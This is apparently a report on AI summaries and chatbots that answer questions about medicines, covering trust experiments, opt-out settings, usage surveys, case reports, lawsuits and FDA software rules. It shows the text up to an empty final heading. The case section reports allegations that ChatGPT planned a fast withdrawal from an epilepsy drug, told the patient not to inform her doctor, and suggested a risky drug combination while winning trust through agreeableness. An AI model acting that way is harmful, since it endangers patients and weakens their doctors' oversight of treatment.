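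First-person doubt improved people's accuracy by nine percentage points, even though it was added to answers at random. In that group, people were about as accurate on answers without a phrase expressing doubt (73.6%) as on answers with one (75.7%), so the phrases may have made them more careful in general. Impersonal doubt had a smaller effect that wasn't statistically significant. A system that expressed doubt mainly when it was wrong should improve accuracy more, provided it can detect its own errors.

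People who saw the system express doubt in the first person were less willing to use it, scoring 2.91 on a five-point scale compared with 3.25 for those who saw no doubt. Their general beliefs about how trustworthy it was hardly changed. A company therefore has a reason to prefer weaker wording, even though first-person doubt helped people most.

Small differences in phrasing can have a large effect on how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists reliance rates for answers introduced by many different phrases, including 0% for "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% for "I'm completely sure it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests that each comes from only about 25 judgments. The gap between 0% and 92% is still far too large to be due to chance, but the gap between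 "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be.

Li and Aral tested a more visual way to signal doubt, highlighting statements in green if Google had found similar content online and in orange if it had found conflicting content or none. On average, highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points, nearly twice as much as links raised it, and also lowered trust on the vaccine question. Answers with only orange highlighting scored 0.34 points lower than answers with both colors.

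The paper concludes that both versions reduce trust, but its figures make this uncertain for the two-color version. If participants saw each version about half the time, the two-color version's effect would be close to zero (−0.157 + 0.338/2 ≈ 0.01). That would be good, since a system that marks both its strong and weak statements shouldn't make people distrust everything.

Highlighting also had the less welcome effect of reducing the time participants spent on each highlighted answer by about five seconds. In Kim and colleagues' study, by contrast, people in the first-person group more often searched the internet themselves after an answer that expressed doubt. One difference is that Kim and colleagues asked people to find the correct answer, while Li and Aral only asked for a rating. Someone with a sick child has a strong reason to keep looking, but may settle for the uncertain answer if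 nothing else is quick to find.

### General warnings

Putting the same warning on every answer is easier than flagging doubt about particular statements, and Google already puts one below its overviews. There appears to be no randomized test of such warnings on drug questions. The nearest evidence comes from another group in Li and Aral's experiment, who read a short explanation of how Google's AI search works. The explanation listed limitations such as misrepresented facts and bias, but also described safeguards and high-quality sources.

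On average the explanation had no effect on trust, and people who had never used generative AI trusted the answers more after reading it. A plain warning without the reassuring parts might have a different effect. But a company shouldn't assume that a general notice makes people more careful, especially one that also includes praise for the product.

### Showing, moving and hiding summaries

The choice of default for search depends on whether people make better decisions with a summary on the page. Xu, Dash and colleagues came close to testing this for health in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025). They showed 2,004 people mock results pages on four debated health topics. Some pages had no AI summary, and the others had one at the top or in the middle that emphasized either benefits or harms.

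Seeing a summary moved people's attitudes towards the position it described by about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough for the average person who saw one to lean further that way than about 60% of those who didn't. Effects on what people said they intended to do were less consistent. Summaries about harms reduced these intentions by 0.21 standard deviations, while summaries about benefits had no significant effect.

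For medicines, this suggests that a summary with a prominent warning could discourage some people from taking a risky drug, but also from taking one they need if the warning is wrong or doesn't apply to them. People who trusted AI more were more easily swayed. Summaries about benefits also had more influence on people who knew less about the topic, as may well be true of patients with a new prescription.

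Moving the summary down the page made less difference than removing it. A summary about harms shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations more at the top than in the middle, but placement had no significant effect on intentions. So a lower position might lead people to open more pages, as Agarwal and Sen's experiment suggested, but have little effect on what they plan to do.

A mock page can show what people intend to do, but not what they do when they need an answer. A live service can test this by randomly showing people different versions of a page. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind, about news rather than medication, in The Washington Post's site search. In late 2024, 10,922 readers got an AI answer above the search results and 26,639 got the results alone.

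None of these experiments had members of the public decide on a dose, check a drug interaction or respond to a possible overdose. The evidence that confident wrong answers mislead people comes from general medical questions, and the evidence on hiding health summaries covers only attitudes and intentions. Randomly hiding summaries on drug searches could fill much of this gap, but for suspected overdoses the experiment would need a safer design, such as showing everyone a poison centre's number and varying only the text below it.

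## Usage records and surveys on avoiding AI answers

A search company may not have tested the exact default it is considering, but it always has usage records. People who leave an AI summary on may not know how to turn it off, or may never get around to it, so the company can't assume they are happy with it just because few people turn it off.

### Ways to avoid AI answers in late 2026

The options differ a lot between search engines.

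| Search engine | Lasting option | Option for one search | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | None in Google's own settings; Chrome users can make the Web filter their default | Select the Web filter or add "-ai" to the query | The Chrome method covers only searches typed into that browser's search bar |
| Bing | Install a preview browser extension | Add "-ai" to the query | The extension also makes Bing the default search engine |
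| DuckDuckGo | Set Search Assist to "Never" | Start from a separate AI-free page | The company's chatbot has its own switch |
| Brave | Turn off "Answer with AI" | Not needed if the setting holds | Clearing the site's data can bring the answers back |

*You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search* (Corbett, 2026) explains the two Google workarounds. Adding "-ai" to a search removes the overview, because a hyphen before a word makes Google filter that word out, but this works badly for searches that involve the term "AI". Doctors often shorten "aromatase inhibitor", a type of breast cancer drug, to "AI", so a patient who adds "-ai" to a search about letrozole might lose useful pages about their medicine.

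To make the Web filter permanent in Chrome, people have to add a custom search engine in the browser's settings, paste in a line of code and make that search engine the default. Corbett did this and lost Wikipedia summaries, many search suggestions and the search bar's calculator, which a parent might want when working out a dose from a child's weight.

People trying to turn off Google's AI Overviews can also find the wrong setting. Engadget's *How to turn off Google’s AI Overviews in web searches* describes searching Google for how to turn them off in Chrome. The first result explained a setting from when overviews were still an experiment, and a note further down that page said the setting doesn't disable them all. Google's current help page still gives instructions for turning off "AI in Search", but that switch belongs to Labs, the company's program for testing new features.

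Bing once had a menu setting for turning Copilot responses on or off, but the tutorial *Enable or Disable Copilot Response in Bing Search Results* now carries a notice that the setting is no longer available. In June 2026, Microsoft released a Chrome and Edge extension that turns Bing's AI features on or off with one click, according to PPC Land's *bing now lets you turn off ai search results with one click* (2026). Installing the extension also makes Bing the browser's default search engine, according to WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Lets Bing Users Turn Off Copilot AI Answers* (2026).

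DuckDuckGo has the simplest lasting setting, a menu where people select "Never". Brave has a similar switch, but in the forum thread *How to remove AI (in brave search)*, one person complains that the settings revert after a single search. In another thread, *AI answer won't go away on Android*, a user had turned AI answers off in the browser app but still had to turn off a separate switch in Brave's search settings for every search. Someone replied that the search setting should last as long as the user doesn't clear the site's data. People who clear that data regularly for privacy would have to keep turning the answers off. These posts don't show how often the setting fails.

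### The control for website owners

In June 2026, Google announced a setting that lets website owners keep their content out of AI Overviews and AI Mode while staying in the ordinary results (Maxwell, 2026, *Google to Add Clearer Sources In AI Searches*). The setting does not turn off the AI answers themselves. The announcement followed a ruling by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority that required Google to give publishers more control over how its AI products use their content. Google planned to test the setting with a small group of British sites and then expand it worldwide. The rollout was under way by August 1, when Southern (2026), in *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now*, discussed what the setting covers.

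Readers can't use this setting to turn summaries off, and it could make some summaries worse. Suppose a national health service withdrew its page on methotrexate, an arthritis drug taken weekly. Someone who searched for the drug could still get an overview, but Google would have to base it on other pages, which might emphasize the weekly schedule less. If unreliable sites withdrew instead, the overviews might improve.

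Google has also promised users a privacy switch, according to *You can soon block Google's AI from training on your Search history* (Bonggolto, 2026). It will limit what Google's AI learns from people's searches, but it won't remove AI answers from their results.

### Google's dispute with schools

In September 2026, the school districts of New York and Los Angeles, the two largest in the United States, announced one-year moratoriums on students' use of generative AI. On November 3, *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026) announced changes to Google's controls for schools. *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes the announcement as saying that Search, the Gemini chatbot and two related products will be "entirely off" for school students until administrators turn them on. The change takes effect in 2027. *Google is making it harder for schools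 to say no to AI* (McNeal, 2026) reports that students whose schools reject the AI features will see a message that Search is unavailable.

This is an opt-in default, but schools have to accept or refuse AI answers and ordinary links together. Taking away the links lowers u, the value of going without an AI answer in the earlier calculation, because a student who gets no AI answer also loses the pages they would have read instead. The AI answer then looks more worthwhile, even though it is no more accurate.

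Senator Bernie Sanders accused Google of "extortion", while the company said it was giving schools "more choice, not less" (Tangermann, 2026, *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews*). Google also said its AI features for schools would guide students through problems step by step instead of giving quick answers. Kelly Gonez, a member of the Los Angeles school board, called Google's policy an attempt to "hold school districts hostage" (Merod, 2026, *How are schools responding to Google’s AI Search controversy?*).

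By November 16, the Los Angeles school district had removed AI Overviews from Google searches on its devices, Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey (2026) report for the Associated Press in *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access*. The district, which has half a million students, called the suspension temporary and had probably used a third-party tool to make the change.

Google says it can't take AI out of its search products, but the Los Angeles block shows that an institution can remove the summaries and keep the links. A hospital or care home could presumably do the same on its own computers. This wouldn't help patients searching on their phones at home, where many decide whether to take another pill.

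### Why Google might not want an off switch

Tracy Pizzo, who worked at Google until 2022, has a legal theory about why the company won't let schools turn off AI Overviews. Online publishers had sued Google under antitrust law, arguing that AI Overviews were a separate product from Search. According to Pizzo, the judge dismissed the cases after deciding that the two were integrated, so an off switch for schools would be evidence that Google can separate them. For *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?* (2026), NPR put this theory to antitrust experts, who were not entirely convinced but didn't rule it out. Google did not respond to NPR's questions about it. If the theory is right, Google's refusal is little evidence of whether its summaries help people.

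Advertising could be another reason for avoiding AI answers. In October 2026, Google said it had expanded its test of ads in AI Mode and AI Overviews to include "certain pharmaceutical products". Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Ads For AI Mode & AI Overviews May Show Pharmaceutical Drugs* that the test includes prescription drugs, covers only the United States and puts the ads in sections labeled "Sponsored". Google told Schwartz that its advertising policies had not recently changed. Schwartz looked for the new ads but didn't find any.

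The test of ads inside overviews may give Google a financial reason to keep showing overviews for drug searches. But Google can also sell ads on a results page without an overview, so the incentive depends on whether a drug search earns more with one. The announcement doesn't include that comparison. The new ads can't explain why Google made overviews unavoidable, because it did so long before this test.

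There is also no evidence that advertisers influence what the summaries contain. A more immediate concern is that someone who has just read about a drug's side effects may mistake the ad below the summary for part of the answer. Researchers could test this in an experiment by asking people which parts of the page were paid for.

### What people click

In July 2025, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, published a study that used browsing records to track the Google searches 900 American adults made that March. People clicked a link inside the AI summary on only 1% of visits to pages that had one.

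At that rate, if 1,000 people got an overview about a drug's dose, only about 10 would open a page it cited. The number for medicines may be higher, because Pew counted searches on every subject and people may check more carefully when their health is at stake. Even if ten times as many people checked, 90% would rely on the summary or something else they had read.

People in the study also ended their browsing session on 26% of the pages with a summary, compared with 16% of those without one. Someone who has just read the wrong dose has as little reason to keep searching as someone who has read the right one, and the records don't distinguish between them. A company could therefore be mistaken if it took the higher rate as a sign that the summaries had answered people's questions.

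### Counting the people who avoid AI

Google doesn't appear to publish how often people use its Web filter, so the best available figures come from DuckDuckGo, which benefits when people leave Google. DuckDuckGo runs a version of its search page that turns off every AI feature and tries to filter out AI-generated images. The Thai news site Sanook's *Google ดัน AI หนัก ทำ DuckDuckGo No AI Search ได้รับความสนใจเพิ่ม* (2026) reports that visits to this version averaged 84% above normal from May 19, 2026, when Google presented its plans for more AI in search, and had more than tripled by May 28.

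These are growth rates without a starting number. An 84% increase would bring a page that normally got 10,000 visits a day to 18,400, and one that normally got a million to 1.84 million. The average is also a better guide than the tripling, which was the peak.

Visits to the AI-free page could also have risen sharply without many new users, because during the same period DuckDuckGo was promoting browser extensions that make it the default. Someone who used to visit the page once a week might make 20 visits a day after installing one.

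App installations are closer to a count of people. Between May 20 and 25, DuckDuckGo's installations in the United States rose by an average of 18.1% from the week before, according to the Chinese technology outlet 快科技's *谷歌AI搜索强推引反弹 意外为对手无AI页面引流* (2026). But the app also has AI features, and some people install it for privacy, so not all of the new users were avoiding AI.

Google may have sent some users to DuckDuckGo's AI-free page. In June, people who searched for phrases such as "no AI" apparently got an AI Overview that recommended it. Bonggolto (2026), in *Google Search is sending users to DuckDuckGo to avoid AI search results*, describes a screenshot that DuckDuckGo posted.

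### Surveys on use and trust

Surveys can reach people who never change a setting or complain. In a June 2024 poll by KFF, an American health policy organization, 17% of adults said they used AI chatbots for health information at least once a month. Yet 56% of AI users were not confident that chatbots' health information was accurate. People may keep asking chatbots health questions without trusting them much, perhaps because they are quick and free or because no doctor is available.

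The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania got a more favorable result in April 2025, when 63% of respondents rated AI-generated health information as somewhat or very reliable. The two surveys used different questions, so this doesn't prove that trust rose in the ten months between them. A person could also choose "somewhat reliable" for a source that they would trust on sore throats but not on blood thinners.

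A Pew survey later in 2025 asked about AI summaries in search results. Of the Americans who had seen them, 20% found them extremely or very useful, 52% somewhat useful, and 28% not very or not at all useful. About half had at least some trust in them, but only 6% trusted them a lot. Most respondents seem neither enthusiastic about the summaries nor strongly opposed to them. Like the other two surveys, this one didn't ask specifically about doses.

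Seeing a doctor or pharmacist afterwards could correct a wrong answer only if it happens in time. Someone who has read about a lump can usually wait for an appointment, but someone who asks at midnight whether to take two more painkillers will have swallowed them before the clinic opens. So even if most people who ask AI about their health later see a clinician, those visits protect them less against a wrong dose than against a wrong diagnosis.

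It also matters whether people used AI before or after seeing a doctor. People may turn to AI after an appointment because they didn't understand the instructions for a new prescription. A survey that records only whether they used AI and saw a doctor would count them as having checked the AI's answer with the doctor, although the doctor never heard about it.

### What a low opt-out rate means

A simple formula shows why few opt-outs can't prove that people are satisfied. Let s be the share of people who would rather not see AI summaries, k the share of those people who know how to turn them off, and a the share of those who know and actually do it. The opt-out rate is then

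s × k × a.

Here are three made-up cases.

| Case | Would rather not see summaries (s) | Know how to turn them off (k) | Actually do it (a) | Opt-out rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most people are content | 4% | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| The setting is hard to find | 40% | 20% | 50% | 4% |
| People rarely change settings | 40% | 80% | 12.5% | 4% |

A company that saw only the 4% figure couldn't tell these cases apart. The second and third are both realistic. Engadget's search led first to an outdated instruction, and many people in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues kept Bing out of forgetfulness or laziness. The inference fails completely for Google, which has no lasting opt-out setting, so its opt-out rate would be zero even if everyone disliked the summaries.

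However, there is some evidence that most people don't mind AI summaries. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, hiding the summaries did not change users' satisfaction with Google. If 40% of users strongly disliked them, hiding them probably should have raised satisfaction, so a low opt-out rate may mostly reflect indifference.

A company could estimate s more directly by asking everyone to choose, with neither option selected in advance. This would make nearly everyone aware of the setting and remove most of the effort of changing it. But it would still measure only what people prefer, and someone who has never noticed a wrong dose in a summary may choose to keep the summaries.

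### What complaints mean

The opposite inference, that many complaints show widespread dislike, is just as weak. People whose Brave setting works have no reason to write about it on a forum. Reporters can easily find parents who campaign against AI in schools, while parents who don't care about the issue rarely attend school board meetings. Tangermann writes that users have been pleading for an AI-free Google, which is clearly true of some, but doesn't estimate how many.

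Praise can also come from an unrepresentative group. Weinberg calls DuckDuckGo's optional summary the company's highest-rated search feature. People who dislike the summary can turn it off, and they probably stop rating it once they do. The remaining ratings come mostly from people who kept it, so they would tend to be high even if the summary were unpopular overall. People who dislike an unavoidable summary can't opt out this way, so its ratings are hard to compare with those of an optional one.

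People who avoid AI answers may also not be those most at risk from them. Someone who pastes code into Chrome's settings or installs an extension is probably comfortable with technology. An 80-year-old with weak kidneys and twelve prescriptions is more likely to be harmed by a wrong dose and probably less likely to change a setting. A summary that is on by default could therefore have a high opt-out rate and still reach most of the people it could hurt.

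## Case reports and lawsuits

Usage records show what people click but not whether anyone was harmed. Case reports and lawsuits start with a person who was harmed and trace what a chatbot told them. A case report is a published account of one patient, usually by the clinicians who treated them. A complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, gives only the plaintiff's version of events. Three cases involving ChatGPT, two of them fatal, are detailed enough to follow step by step.

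### Bromide in place of table salt

Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk's *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who worried about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride). He asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet and came away thinking bromide could replace it. Doctors once used bromide as a sedative, but it builds up in the body and can cause bromism, a form of poisoning with psychiatric symptoms. Bromism was linked to nearly 10% of psychiatric admissions in the early 20th century, according to BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity*.

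The man bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. He then went to a Seattle hospital, convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him, and soon began hallucinating (Dolan, 2025, *His psychosis was a mystery*). Staff consulted poison control centers, and his behavior led to an involuntary psychiatric hold (Psychiatric Times, 2025). His blood tests were abnormal, but they didn't point to bromism until his doctors learned what he had been taking. He recovered with treatment.

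Clinicians diagnosed the poisoning, but they relied on the patient's account of ChatGPT's role because they never saw the conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide and noted that context mattered, but it contained no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account plausible but doesn't establish what he read. Bromide can replace chloride in some uses outside the diet, such as cleaning, so he may have read a statement that was true of cleaning and applied it to food.

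In response, OpenAI pointed to its terms, which state that its services aren't meant for diagnosing or treating health conditions, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. A spokesperson also said the company was training its products to encourage people to seek professional advice, according to a later Live Science article, *Diagnostic dilemma*. The terms would have done little for this man even if he had read them, because as far as he knew, he was changing his diet, not treating an illness.

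### The death of Bowen Wan

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old woman in Seattle, had epilepsy and had taken the anti-seizure drug lamotrigine for several years. WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman's death* (2026) reports that she had trouble with her memory and speech and, when she learned she was losing her job, feared these problems would make it hard to find another. She asked ChatGPT to help her reduce her dose. She averaged more than 1,500 messages a week with ChatGPT in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026).

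Her parents allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for coming off the drug within weeks and later sped it up. They also allege that it described her symptoms as part of recovery and at one point advised her not to tell her doctor about the plan. The New York Times reported on logs of her chats, in which she raised concerns about reducing the drug at least 158 times. ChatGPT occasionally told her to talk to her doctors and trust them, but it usually didn't.

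Wan reduced her dose and, according to the lawsuit, had seizures as she did so. She died on February 12, 2026. A medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, or SUDEP.

That finding leaves open whether the lower dose contributed. SUDEP is the diagnosis when someone with epilepsy dies suddenly and doctors find no other cause. It kills roughly 1 in 1,000 adults with epilepsy each year, including some who take their medicine as prescribed. But frequent convulsive seizures are the main known risk factor, so reducing a drug that prevents them could plausibly raise the risk. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested the parents' claim about the cause of death. They sued OpenAI and its chief executive in California in October 2026. They argue that ChatGPT effectively practiced medicine without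 a license when it designed the schedule, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

The American label for lamotrigine warns that stopping suddenly can cause seizures, and it gives a minimum period for tapering off. But the label isn't enough to decide whether a particular reader should stop, so a model could quote it accurately and still give dangerous advice.

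### The death of Sam Nelson

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old college student in California, asked ChatGPT about recreational drugs over about 18 months, including how much to take, what to combine and how to manage side effects. SFGate's *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026) used his chat logs to bring the case to public attention in January 2026. According to his parents' complaint, he had used ChatGPT as his main search engine in high school. When his mother asked whether it was always reliable, he told her it had access to everything on the internet and so "had to be right" (quoted in Ars Technica's *Will I be OK?*, 2026).

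Rob Eleveld, head of the AI watchdog group Transparency Coalition, drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact. Futurism's *Trip Sitter* quotes him as saying there was "zero chance" that general models could ever be safe for this purpose, because they learned from everything on the internet, including what is false. Neither conclusion follows, because the source of a model's training text doesn't establish whether a particular answer is right.

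When Nelson first asked ChatGPT about drugs, in late 2023, it responded with refusals and warnings, according to Virdi's *When ChatGPT Gives Drug Advice*. His parents allege that this changed after OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* reports their claim that OpenAI's published rules for its models' behavior now called for informing people about drug use without trying to change their minds or seeming preachy.

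In their most serious allegation, the parents claim that on May 31, 2025, the day their son died, ChatGPT suggested a second drug to relieve nausea from one he had already taken, without warning him about the combination (ABA Journal, *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son's drug-induced death*). Their lawyers call the death an accidental overdose that followed months of encouragement to take greater risks (Tech Justice Law, *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*).

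Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports that OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said the conversations took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. OpenAI added that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care and that the company has kept improving its responses in sensitive situations. It retired GPT-4o in February 2026. The retirement is relevant to whether the same thing could happen today, but not to whether the old model's answers contributed to Nelson's death. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* quotes a demand from the plaintiffs' side that OpenAI pause ChatGPT Health until independent testing shows it to be safe.

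### From single cases to rates

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege, among other things, that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice after winning users' trust by being agreeable, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it would keep adding safeguards.

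The eight lawsuits are not independent measurements of how widespread the problem is. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the states are suing under consumer protection laws and accuse the company of deceiving people about safety. A court could decide whether it did without determining how often ChatGPT is wrong about medicines.

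A well-documented case can show that a particular route to harm exists, sometimes one that researchers weren't testing. The expert-graded tests mostly put each question in a new conversation. Wan raised her concerns at least 158 times, so she could have received a bad reply even if such replies were rare. If replies were independent and equally likely to be safe, each would need about a 99.97% chance of being safe for her to have a 95% chance of getting 158 safe replies in a row (0.9997¹⁵⁸ ≈ 0.95). But replies in a long chat are not independent, because the model generates each one from the messages before it. Once one reply has supported a plan, later replies may support it too, which is a reason to test whole conversations.

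Individual cases can't show how often chatbots cause harm, because some people will die soon after asking a chatbot about their medicine whatever it tells them. Suppose a million adults with epilepsy used ChatGPT for health questions. At the usual rate, about 1,000 of them would die of SUDEP within a year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Wan's use of ChatGPT before she died is therefore weak evidence on its own. The logs are much stronger evidence, since they connect the chatbot to a specific change in her treatment. There is no log in the bromide case, but the poison was unusual and the patient explained where he got the idea.

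A case also can't show what would have happened without AI, which is the quantity u in the earlier calculations. Without ChatGPT, Wan might have called her neurologist, or she might have stopped her medication abruptly on her own.

### Errors that AI prevents

Case reports and lawsuits also tend to miss the errors that AI prevents, because a prevented error leaves no injury to report or sue over. In some of the logged replies in Wan's case, the AI told her to talk to her doctors. If she had followed that advice and stayed on her medicine, newspapers would never have reported her case. So even if published harms outnumber published rescues, that doesn't show that harms are more common.

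Suppose two chatbots each contribute to 50 serious medication injuries a year, but the first prevents five others and the second prevents 500. If only the injuries come to light, the two look identical, although one does a lot of harm on balance and the other a lot of good.

Poison centers could supply part of what is missing, because they record what people swallowed regardless of what those people blame. Centers in the United States handle about two million human exposures a year, and staff record the substance, the reason and the outcome. To study AI's role, staff would also need to ask callers where they got the dosing information and record the answer in a standard way. Otherwise, a parent who gave too much ibuprofen because of a chatbot looks the same in the data as one who misread the bottle.

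A change in the total number of calls would be hard to interpret. Calls would fall if AI answers prevented overdoses, but also if people who had overdosed asked a chatbot instead of phoning. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by checking whether hospital admissions for poisoning also fell. If admissions held steady or rose while calls fell, chatbots might be replacing calls without preventing poisonings.

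Error-reporting systems, which collect accounts of medication mistakes from health workers and sometimes patients, are better suited to finding cases where AI helped prevent harm. Many accept near misses, meaning errors that someone caught before they hurt anyone. For example, a pharmacist could report that a mother questioned a tenfold overdose on a prescription because a chatbot had given her a much lower dose. But reporting is usually voluntary, so a rise in such reports could mean that AI was catching more errors or that more pharmacists were asking about AI use.

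### Which default would have changed the outcome

All three people asked ChatGPT directly rather than being shown an AI answer at the top of a search page, so these cases are poor evidence against unavoidable summaries in particular. A setting to switch summaries off would have made no difference. An opt-in for health questions probably wouldn't have either, because people who keep returning to a chatbot for advice would very likely have opted in.

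Of the three policies, only withholding by default might have helped, though probably not in the bromide case. A filter for drug questions could easily miss a question about replacing chloride, which names no medicine and seems to be about chemistry. It would have been more useful for ChatGPT to ask what the replacement was for. If the man had answered that he wanted to eat it, the danger would have been obvious.

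Wan's request fits a withheld class almost exactly, because she wanted to reduce a prescribed drug. A system could refuse to write a schedule unless her prescriber had already agreed to the change, and still explain that trouble with memory and speech is worth raising with a neurologist, who might adjust the treatment safely. Because she apparently had a doctor to ask, an AI answer would need higher confidence to be worth giving. But the system would have had to follow the rule each time she came back with a new worry or rephrased the question, since a single lapse could have given her the schedule.

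Nelson's case is the closest to a comparison of two defaults, since ChatGPT first refused his questions and later answered them. If his parents are right about what it told him on his last day, a refusal that night might have saved him, but it might also have left him to guess. That second risk is the usual argument for harm reduction, giving people who will take drugs anyway the information to do so less dangerously. The early refusals don't settle the argument, because they evidently didn't end his interest in drugs or stop him asking. A default that refused to suggest doses or combinations, but always gave overdose warning signs and an emergency number, would avoid the worst of both risks.

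## What regulators say about software that advises on medicines

No medical regulator had approved ChatGPT before Bowen Wan asked it to help her come off her epilepsy drug. Yet in the United States, an app that calculates insulin doses for people with diabetes is a medical device. Device law covers software, but whether it applies depends on what a product is for, which leaves a large gap for products that answer questions on any subject.

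### The American exemption

In the United States, software is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016, Congress took some clinical decision support out of that definition. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, published its current reading of the exemption on January 6, 2026, and reissued it with a minor correction on January 29. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

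1. It doesn't analyze medical images, or signals from laboratory instruments and monitors.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives one recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

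The first criterion rarely matters for dosing. A single blood test result, such as a creatinine level, counts as medical information, but software that uses a stream of readings from a glucose monitor fails the criterion because the readings form a pattern. The second criterion is stricter than it looks, because the FDA expects general medical information to be verified, reliable and free of material omissions. Drug labels meet that standard, but an anonymous forum post presumably wouldn't.

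The third and fourth criteria exclude advice to patients from the exemption, which relies on a trained person to catch the software's mistakes. A pharmacist who sees the relevant label passage beside a patient's kidney result can reject a bad dose, but the lay readers in Shekar and colleagues' study had trouble spotting bad answers. Under the guidance, software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. However, other policies list lower-risk functions for which the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules.

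Even a doctor may not have time to check a software recommendation when a decision is urgent. The FDA says urgency worsens automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on suggestions from automated systems, so software for time-critical decisions fails the fourth criterion. In the guidance's examples, software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes the heart drug digoxin is exempt, but software that estimates whether a patient has digoxin poisoning and recommends the antidote for those at high risk is a device.

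To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends explaining what information the software needs, how its developers built and tested it, and which facts about the patient are missing or doubtful. It also suggests that alerts about drug interactions link directly to an up-to-date source, such as the government's database of drug labels. It makes sense to show a pharmacist this information, but none of the four criteria sets a minimum accuracy, so a tool could qualify for the exemption and still give wrong doses fairly often.

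### When software recommends one drug

Software can meet the third criterion if it gives a professional a list of treatment options, but not if it gives a specific directive. Under the January guidance, however, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic for a professional to consider, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Another is software that drafts a treatment plan, including possible medicines, for a patient with cognitive impairment, for a professional to review, revise and finalize. The FDA would still focus its oversight on the first product if it also analyzed spectroscopy readings to diagnose the infection, and on the second if it also analyzed brain scans for the treatment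 plan.

The antibiotic example depends heavily on judgment, because doctors can often choose between several antibiotics and the guidance has no test for deciding when only one is appropriate. A developer could treat the software's first choice as the only suitable one. The FDA's promise not to enforce the rules is also weaker than an exemption, because the software remains a device and the agency could later decide to enforce them.

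Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, presented the guidance as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The law firm Covington concludes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the guidance keeps many existing policies and isn't a fundamental deregulatory shift. That seems right for advice to patients, which was outside the exemption before and still is. Gonzalez and Newberger point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that the FDA made these changes without asking for public comment, which they consider unusual for revisions of this size.

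### One dosing question in three products

The 80-year-old woman in the earlier kidney example has an estimated clearance of about 32 mL/min. The American label for gabapentin, a drug for seizures and nerve pain, sets a range of 400 to 1,400 mg a day at that level of kidney function, and up to 3,600 mg a day for someone with healthy kidneys.

Suppose a doctor asks a tool made for clinicians how much gabapentin a patient can take. The patient asks a health chatbot connected to her records the same question, and her daughter types it into a search engine.

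| Criterion | Clinician's tool | Health chatbot | Search summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No images or signals | Met: creatinine is a single test result | Met | Met |
| Medical information | Met if the tool uses the drug label | Uncertain if the model relies on its training | Uncertain if it relies on unverified web pages |
| Advice to a professional | Met if it gives the label's range as information for the doctor to consider | Not met | Not met |
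| Professional can review the basis | Met if it shows the label passage, the clearance calculation and any missing facts | Not met | Not met |
| Result | Exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt |

Even if all three products gave the same answer, only the doctor's would be exempt. The insulin calculator in the guidance is a close real-world parallel. It fails the third criterion because it is for patients, and the fourth because the decision is urgent.

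But losing the exemption doesn't make software a device. The exemption matters only for software that would otherwise meet the definition of a device, and whether it does depends on what the maker intends. The FDA has also long treated electronic copies of medical reference books, with ordinary text search, as outside the definition. A summary that repeats gabapentin's full dosing table resembles such a book, but one that uses the woman's age and kidney function to pick her dose does more than a book can.

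### The intended-use problem

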